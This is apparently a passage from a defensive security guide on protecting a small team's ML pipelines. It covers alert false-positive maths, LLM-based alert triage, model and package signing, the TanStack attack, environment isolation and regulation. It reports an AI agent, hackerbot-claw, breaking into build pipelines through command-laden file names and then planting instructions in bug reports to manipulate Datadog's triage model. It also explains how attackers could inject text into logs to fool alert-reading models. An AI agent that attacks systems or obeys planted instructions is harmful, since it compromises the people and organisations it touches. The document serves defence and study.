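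Looking only at the most serious alerts doesn't solve the problem. Cao and colleagues identified 19 kinds of critical alert, such as a user gaining unauthorised privileges. These occurred only 98 times in all the attacks, so fewer than half of the attacks produced one, and by then the damage was done. The researchers recommend looking for short sequences of two to four less serious alerts. In one such sequence, the attacker downloads source code over an unencrypted connection, builds it into the kernel and then erases the traces. The paper reports this sequence in 60% of the attacks, but it also reports that the most frequent sequence appeared only 14 times, so the 60% figure is doubtful.

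Their model did detect ransomware on a decoy database, and the security team heard about it twelve days before a similar attack reached the centre's real systems. One success isn't enough to calculate a detection rate.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary events that even when the false-alarm rate is tiny, most alarms are false.

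Suppose a cluster produces 10 million events a day and 10 of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless ones:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000
- Chance that an alarm is real: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take 84 hours. Even if all ten members of the claims team did nothing else, they would fall behind.

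Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would save the team about 75 hours a day, while raising the 99% detection rate would hardly help. The ten malicious events may well belong to one intrusion, and catching any of them could be enough to reveal it. If detections were independent, a detector that caught half of malicious events would have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

Suppose instead that the system raises an alarm only when two independent signals both trigger, each with the same error rates. False alarms fall to 9,999,990 × 0.0001², or about 0.1 a day (one every ten days). The system still catches 9.8 of the 10 malicious events.

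Real signals are seldom independent, because the same harmless event often sets off more than one. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants attributed most false alarms to legitimate behaviour that matched the rule. For example, a researcher who moves a training run to another cloud region reads a lot of data, logs in from a new address and sends a large file to an unfamiliar destination. These actions correctly match three rules, even though the researcher is doing legitimate work.

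If the second signal also appears in 20% of the first one's false alarms, 200 false alarms a day remain instead of 0.1. At 1%, 10 remain. The two signals can also fail together, since an attacker who disables the host sensor stops every rule that depends on it from firing.

It therefore helps to combine signals that have different innocent explanations. High GPU power use without a scheduled job might come from a faulty record, and an unfamiliar program might be a new library, but few harmless events cause both. Adding a second rule about unusual downloads to an existing one would help much less, because the same harmless event could trigger both.

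Failed attacks need separate treatment. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues distinguish real attacks from failed attempts and from harmless behaviour that triggers an alert. An internet-facing server receives attempts all day, so only persistent ones, like the blocked requests at Hugging Face, should reach a person.

### Language models as alert readers

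A language model can process thousands of alerts without fatigue, and it can use context that a fixed rule ignores. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a system called BewAIre that labels each proposed code change as malicious or benign. The company receives nearly 10,000 proposed changes a week. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) reports that the first version raised false alarms on over 10% of changes, or about 1,000 a week. Six months of work on the instructions and test examples cut this to 0.03%, or about three a week.

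The improvement is probably real, but the published figures should be read with care. Lamb and colleagues report the 0.03% false-alarm rate for a test set of hundreds of changes, where a single false alarm would exceed 0.1%. The figure makes more sense if it comes from everyday use. They also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is normally the average of the accuracy on malicious changes and the accuracy on harmless ones. Even if the system classified every harmless change correctly, it might have caught only 87% of the malicious ones. It did detect every malicious change in a set drawn from known attacks, though those may be easier to recognise than new ones.

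On 27 February 2026, an AI agent called hackerbot-claw attacked two of Datadog's public code repositories. One had a build pipeline that inserted the names of changed files into a script, so the agent proposed a change with a command in a file name. This was much like the attack on Ultralytics, which used the name of a branch. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, give the times to the second:

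| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:26:25 | The agent proposes its first change |
| 5:26:42 | The pipeline runs the agent's command, which fails |
| 5:26:58 | BewAIre's alert reaches the security team |
| 5:44:30 | The agent proposes a second change |
| 5:44:45 | The pipeline runs the command, this time successfully |
| 5:46:45 | The agent adds a harmless commit on a new branch |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix |

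BewAIre took 33 seconds to detect the attack, but the pipeline ran the command in 17. The first attempt failed because of the attacker's mistake, not the alert. Almost 18 minutes then passed before the second attempt succeeded, which was enough time for a person or an automated program to switch off the vulnerable pipeline.

Permissions limited the damage at Datadog. The pipeline could write to the repository, but Datadog's rules kept it from changing the main branch or approving its own changes, and it had no important secrets. The security company StepSecurity counted at least four successful break-ins among the agent's seven targets, and SC Media reported that the agent did the most damage to Trivy, the scanner that attackers later used against LiteLLM.

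About two hours after the first attack, the agent tried to manipulate an AI model that sorts incoming bug reports for Datadog. It filed two reports containing instructions to the model. The model classified both as attacks and did not follow the instructions.

Attackers could also manipulate a model that sorts security alerts, because they choose some of the text in a log, such as file names and error messages. They could use that text to ask the model to treat the event as a routine test. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Datadog's testers tried to fool BewAIre in this way, but Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the testers succeeded.

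*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites earlier research that calls tools that sort alerts "end of pipe" solutions, because they process too many alerts without reducing the number at the source. The excess often comes from rules that are too broad. Rewriting a rule that produces 500 false alarms a day may be cheaper than paying for a model to read them, and it also removes alerts that someone could manipulate. A model is more useful for questions that rules handle badly, such as what a code change is meant to do.

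### How attackers use monitoring tools

A sensor needs extensive rights to watch every program on a machine. By default, only a privileged user can load eBPF programs into the kernel. A company usually installs the same sensor on every machine and updates all the copies from one place. Anyone who takes over the update process could therefore run code with high privileges across the whole cluster, much as TeamPCP used Trivy to get into other companies' build pipelines.

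Logs and dashboards attract thieves because they collect data from other systems, including medical histories and passwords logged by accident. Attackers can also put secrets there deliberately. In the 2025 attack on tj-actions, a popular set of build steps, malicious code found credentials in the build machine's memory and printed them to the build log. Anyone who could read the log could decode them, and a public project's log could be open to everyone. Dashboards also add their own vulnerabilities. For example, attackers used MLflow to collect cloud credentials in August 2026.

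Automatic scanners are also at risk because they must open files that might be malicious. A scanner that loads a model to see what it does runs any code the model contains. If the scanner runs in a build pipeline that holds publishing keys, malicious code in the model can steal the keys before the scanner finishes its report.

### Setting it up safely

Monitoring tools should have read-only access, but that isn't enough to make them safe, because an identity that can read every password stored in a cluster can use those passwords to change almost anything. The claims team should let its monitoring account read event records and measurements, and explicitly deny it access to stored passwords, the letters and the weights. A host sensor can't be entirely read-only because it needs high privileges to load. The team can still choose one that doesn't accept commands from the central console, though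 it then couldn't use the sensor to isolate a machine remotely. Updates should go through the same lockfile and waiting period as any other package.

Scanners should run in a separate job without credentials or network access. The job receives a file and returns the scan result. The pipeline that publishes software starts only after that, on another machine.

Each machine should send its logs straight to a separate account where it can add records but can't change or delete them. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attacker deleted the pipeline's logs, but copies in a separate account would have survived. An attacker with full control of a machine can still stop the sensor or send false records from then on. Cao and colleagues assume that an intruder may tamper with the monitor on one machine but would struggle to manipulate the monitors on every machine, which is a reason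 to keep some network monitoring outside the machines it watches. The central system should also raise an alert when a machine stops sending records or a sensor reports dropped events.

The team should remove passwords and claimants' details before the logs leave the machine, and delete old logs on a schedule. Investigators want long records because they may not discover an intrusion for months. A sensible compromise is to keep records of logins and program starts for a year, but prompts and replies for only a few weeks.

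A team of ten can't watch a screen all night, so only a few alerts should wake someone. Good candidates are a new administrator account, a notebook's cloud role being used from outside the company, and GPUs running at full power with no job scheduled. Fixed rules should trigger these alerts because they won't follow instructions an attacker plants in a log, as a language model might. A language model can sort the remaining alerts for the team to review in the morning.

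A program can take easily reversed steps before the person on call wakes up, such as suspending a build pipeline, or pausing a training job and withdrawing its credentials. If the alarm is false, the claims team would lose at most the hour of training since the last checkpoint, which is tolerable once a month but not a thousand times a day. The person on call needs the authority and access to take stronger steps, such as shutting down the cluster. The team can test the arrangement by setting off a harmless alert one Saturday night and timing the response.

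## How can a team verify its tools and limit the damage when one fails?

Monitoring helps the claims team after an attacker has got in. The team can also check where a package or model came from before using it, and strictly limit what any one tool can reach. It needs both precautions because several attackers in 2026 published malware that passed the usual origin checks.

### From hash to build record

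A hash shows that a file is the same one that somebody recorded earlier, but not who made it.

A signature shows who vouched for the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A build record, or attestation, is a signed statement of which build system made the file, and from which repository and version of the source code.

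A model usually consists of many files, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group, recommends one signature over a list of them all. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, works this way:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the settings.
2. It writes the hashes into a list and signs the list.
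3. The user's program checks the signature, and whether it belongs to a publisher the user trusts.
4. The program hashes the downloaded files and compares each one with the list.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Users should check the signature after downloading and again just before loading. A valid signature then rules out tampering by the hub or anyone else along the way, but it gives no assurance about how the model behaves.

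Private keys are hard to manage because publishers lose them and attackers steal them. Sigstore, a free signing service, doesn't need long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this account to a new key for a few minutes. The publisher signs and discards the key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces a program that signs and checks models in this way. Users have to specify the identity they expect, because an attacker can also get a valid signature with their own account.

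### How common signatures are

Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that Python projects using Trusted Publishing and the standard GitHub upload step produce build records by default. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included a build record, according to PyPI (2025).

The share of packages with records depends heavily on which packages one counts. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found records for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across four registries, including PyPI. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found them for 40% of PyPI packages in samples of projects that release regularly. If the 40% applied to the 305 dependencies of transformers, about 180 would have no record to check.

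NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs each upload in the uploader's name. This is convenient, but it relies on the hub to confirm who the uploader is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stole the key used to sign its identity tokens. A similar theft from a hub that signs for its users might let the thief sign altered models in anyone's name, although the public log would show the extra signatures.

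Arif and colleagues say that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle, because they treat templates and settings as files they will keep editing.

A signature on the original model may also not cover the copy that people run. Many users download a quantised copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has rounded the weights to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, so nobody could repeat the conversion from the published record alone.

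Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce quantised files from four repositories. Following the model cards reproduced none of the popular 4-bit files they tested. After they supplied a compiler setting and some per-layer choices that the cards left out, seven of eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. The publishers of those seven had done nothing wrong, but users had no easy way to know that. Makers of quantised copies could fix much of the problem with one compiler setting, which gave identical files on every platform tested with almost no loss of quality. The claims team needs the original weights for fine-tuning anyway, so it can check the signature on those and make any quantised copy itself.

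### Signed malware

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Every one had a valid build record. The attack took three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change, and an automatic check ran the proposed code with the main project's rights.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release pipeline also used.
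3. When the release pipeline next ran, it loaded those files. The attacker's code found a short-lived publishing token in the machine's memory and used it to publish.

According to TanStack's postmortem, all the uploads happened within six minutes. The records correctly named TanStack's repository, build service and release workflow, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the malware. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions, across 46 packages, that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

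SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for build systems, separates a trustworthy record from a trustworthy build:

- At Level 1, the build system produces a record, but nobody has to sign it.
- At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record.
- At Level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key.

Several reports described TanStack's records as Level 3, but SLSA (2026) says that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2 and that a Level 3 service would have blocked the poisoned cache. SLSA's maintainers have a reason to defend their standard, but the attack did depend on a shared cache and a reachable token, and Level 3 forbids both. Level 3 doesn't require anyone to check whether the source code is harmless. SLSA version 1.2 added a separate track for securing source code.

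Both pipeline runs that published the malware ended in failure, so even without a better build service, an alert for packages published by failed runs could have revealed the attack within minutes.

Build records are more useful when the attacker changes the pipeline's source, as in LiteLLM's October release, or bypasses the pipeline, as in its March release. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that recording attestations in a lockfile makes a direct upload stand out. But this works only if the project's earlier releases had attestations, and LiteLLM's did not. Santos-Grueiro replayed the March attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx against a rule that looks for missing evidence, and the rule flagged none of the four malicious releases.

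Records can also help once an attack has begun. Martin-Jones says in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that investigators could audit the Ultralytics attack while it was happening because the project had such records.

### Rebuilding a package to check it

A user who doesn't trust a project's pipeline can rebuild the package from source and compare it with the published one. Solarin and colleagues tried this automatically for thousands of packages. Among PyPI packages without a build record, their program completed a rebuild for 49.1%, and 64.6% of those rebuilds matched the published package, ignoring differences in documentation and similar files. The program therefore produced a match for about 32% of the packages in this group, which excluded those with no link to a public repository.

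Most mismatches the researchers investigated had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. Using the build record when rebuilding the same PyPI packages raised the share of matches by only 3.6 percentage points. Packages with compiled code matched far less often than pure Python ones, which is a problem for machine learning because its central libraries are mostly compiled. A team of ten could reasonably rebuild and check one or two small packages that handle its credentials, but it shouldn't attempt this for hundreds of dependencies.

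### What an inventory is for

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages and versions in a program or container. Versions for machine learning, called AIBOM or ML-BOM, add models and datasets. Neither stops an attack. On the morning after the March attack on LiteLLM, the claims team would have had three urgent questions:

- Which containers, laptops and jobs had version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8?
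- Which other package had brought it in?
- Which credentials could those machines read?

A good SBOM covers the first two. For the third, the team has to add a list of the credentials in each environment, which an SBOM doesn't normally include. Without an inventory, someone would have to search every machine by hand.

A model inventory should list each model's exact revision, file hashes, parent model and training data, and the services that use it. If someone takes over the account that published an open model, the team can then find every model it fine-tuned from that one. In May 2026 CISA and its G7 partners published a list of minimum contents for such inventories, covering models, datasets, software, providers and licences. The list is not mandatory, according to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026).

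Model descriptions often omit the training data and base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% declared a base model. Some models have no base model to declare, but nearly all have training data.

Inventories also miss software installed outside the usual process. A list made when a container is built won't include an editor extension or a package that a researcher later adds in a notebook. LiteLLM's SBOM might have omitted Trivy, because Trivy scanned the product but wasn't part of it. The team should also keep old inventories, because the malicious LiteLLM versions were gone within hours, and a list of only current packages could make an infected machine look clean.

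### Four environments

Since some malware will pass every check, the claims team should divide its work by what each part needs to reach.

| Environment | What happens there | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Opening and converting models and datasets from outside | Nothing; the team copies files in and results out |
| Development | Writing and testing code with invented letters | The package mirror, the code repository, selected websites |
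| Training | Running reviewed code on real letters | The letters, the approved models, its own checkpoint folder |
| Release | Building, signing and publishing | The reviewed source code and the places it publishes to |

Each environment needs its own identities, and no laptop should hold release credentials. The release pipeline should start with an empty cache and never run code from an unreviewed pull request, since the attack on TanStack relied on both a reused cache and unreviewed code.

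Training and release machines contact few other systems, so the team can block all their outbound connections except those on a list. A stolen password is then hard to send out, and a cryptocurrency miner can't reach its operators. The team needs to choose the exceptions carefully, because allowing a site for downloads may also allow uploads, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If the team copies approved models to internal storage, it doesn't have to allow the model hub. The block must also cover DNS queries, which the fake torchtriton package used to send out files.

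Short-lived credentials do little against an attacker's code while it is still running on the machine, so they also need narrow permissions. The attacker who targeted TanStack, for example, used a token during the same run that created it.

After a break-in, rebuilding machines is safer than cleaning them, because the team can't be sure it has found everything. A rebuild could go like this:

1. Disconnect the affected machines and save copies of their disks and logs.
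2. From a clean machine, cancel every credential they could read, all at once, unlike Aqua after the Trivy break-in.
3. Create new machines from images and lockfiles that predate the attack.
4. Return to the last checkpoint from before the attack, check its hash against a separate record, and resume training from there.

If the attack began four days ago and the job uses eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, the last step, repeating the work, costs about $2,300. That is much less than the cost of investigating whether someone tampered with the weights.

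### What the claims team should do first

The times below are rough guesses for a team that rents its machines.

| Measure | Effort | What it stops or limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes and a three-day wait | An afternoon | Most newly poisoned packages | Malware that nobody notices for three days |
| Inventory of packages, models and credentials | A day | Nothing directly; it speeds up the response | Software that people install by hand |
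| Signature checks against named publishers and repositories | One or two days | Altered downloads; releases from the wrong repository | Hijacked pipelines; unsigned files |
| Quarantine for outside files | A few days | Malicious pickles, datasets and model code | Backdoors in the weights |
| Outbound block for training and release | About a week | Credential theft, remote control and mining | Misuse of permitted sites; tampering inside a job |
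| Separate release account with short-lived credentials | One or two weeks | Spread from a laptop to published software | Attacks on the release pipeline itself |
| Practised rebuild | A few days, then one day a quarter | Backdoors that survive cleaning | Data that has already left |

Blocking outbound connections deserves a higher priority than the effort involved would suggest, because most of the real attacks on packages in 2026 had to send stolen credentials out. The team could start with the release pipeline because it contacts the fewest other systems.

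### What official guidance and law require

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) is the March 2026 guidance that the US National Security Agency endorsed, and it lists the agency as one of seven foreign partners in the revision. The full text, available as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, recommends software and AI inventories, hashes and signatures, a registry of approved model versions, and isolated systems for testing outside data. It has a short section on frameworks and libraries but little on notebooks, editors or build pipelines. It also leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first.

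NIST's SP 800-218A, from July 2024, is more useful to people who run development tools because it adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general advice on writing secure software and directly covers toolchains and development environments. Following it is voluntary unless a contract requires it.

The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223 in December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says it sets minimum security requirements for everyone in the supply chain, over the whole life of an AI system. A standard isn't law by itself, and the Estonian standards body EVS (2025) lists no directive or regulation linked to this one. The British code of practice from which the standard developed calls for separate environments for development and tuning. According to iTeh Standards' *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), the standard is not meant for academics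 whose systems will be used only in research.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs at the first to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. The third level, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders, is a sensible target for the insurer. The levels concern theft, so a company at a high level could still need other checks against altered training data.

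The EU AI Act is binding, and since 2 August 2025 it has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The act also requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against manipulation, including poisoned data and tampered pre-trained components. That duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone it to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a company should check the current text for its date. A model that drafts replies to claimants is probably not high-risk, but one that prices a person's health insurance would be.

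| Document | Binding? | Does it address development tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, March 2026 | No | Briefly, for frameworks and libraries |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Only through a contract | Yes, most directly |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only through a contract | Partly, through infrastructure and suppliers |
| RAND's security levels | No | As routes to the weights |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the providers it covers | No, it sets results and leaves the tools to the provider |

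### Do strict controls drive people around them?

Researchers often object that controls like these slow their work, and that people then find ways around them. The record partly supports this objection. Just before the October attack, LiteLLM relaxed its rule about the office laptop so it could ship fixes daily.

Santos-Grueiro studied an optional rule in pnpm, the JavaScript installer, that rejects a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release. The rule blocked the newest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. Of 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, 37.1% had added exemptions.

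Most of those exemptions named an exact version, which is a reasonable way to admit one reviewed release. But 290 repositories exempted whole packages. Such an exemption for axios, a popular package that an attacker poisoned in March 2026, would also have admitted a malicious version.

The rule's benefit was also modest. It flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases in reconstructed attacks, and the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 without comparing any evidence. Most of the releases were JavaScript packages, and the study didn't measure how much work people lost, but the results suggest that a more elaborate control isn't always better.

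Controls also last longer when people don't have to think about them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites usability studies in which developers' willingness to sign software depended strongly on how well signing fitted into their existing work. PyPI's default build records follow this principle. The claims team can do the same by making its package mirror faster than PyPI and giving everyone a ready-made development machine. It can reserve the strictest rules for training and release.

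Some requests will still need an exception. The person who can override the waiting period for packages should be able to grant one within an hour, with an expiry date. If a rule keeps needing exceptions, the team should change it before people start working around it, for example by keeping the claims letters on their laptops.
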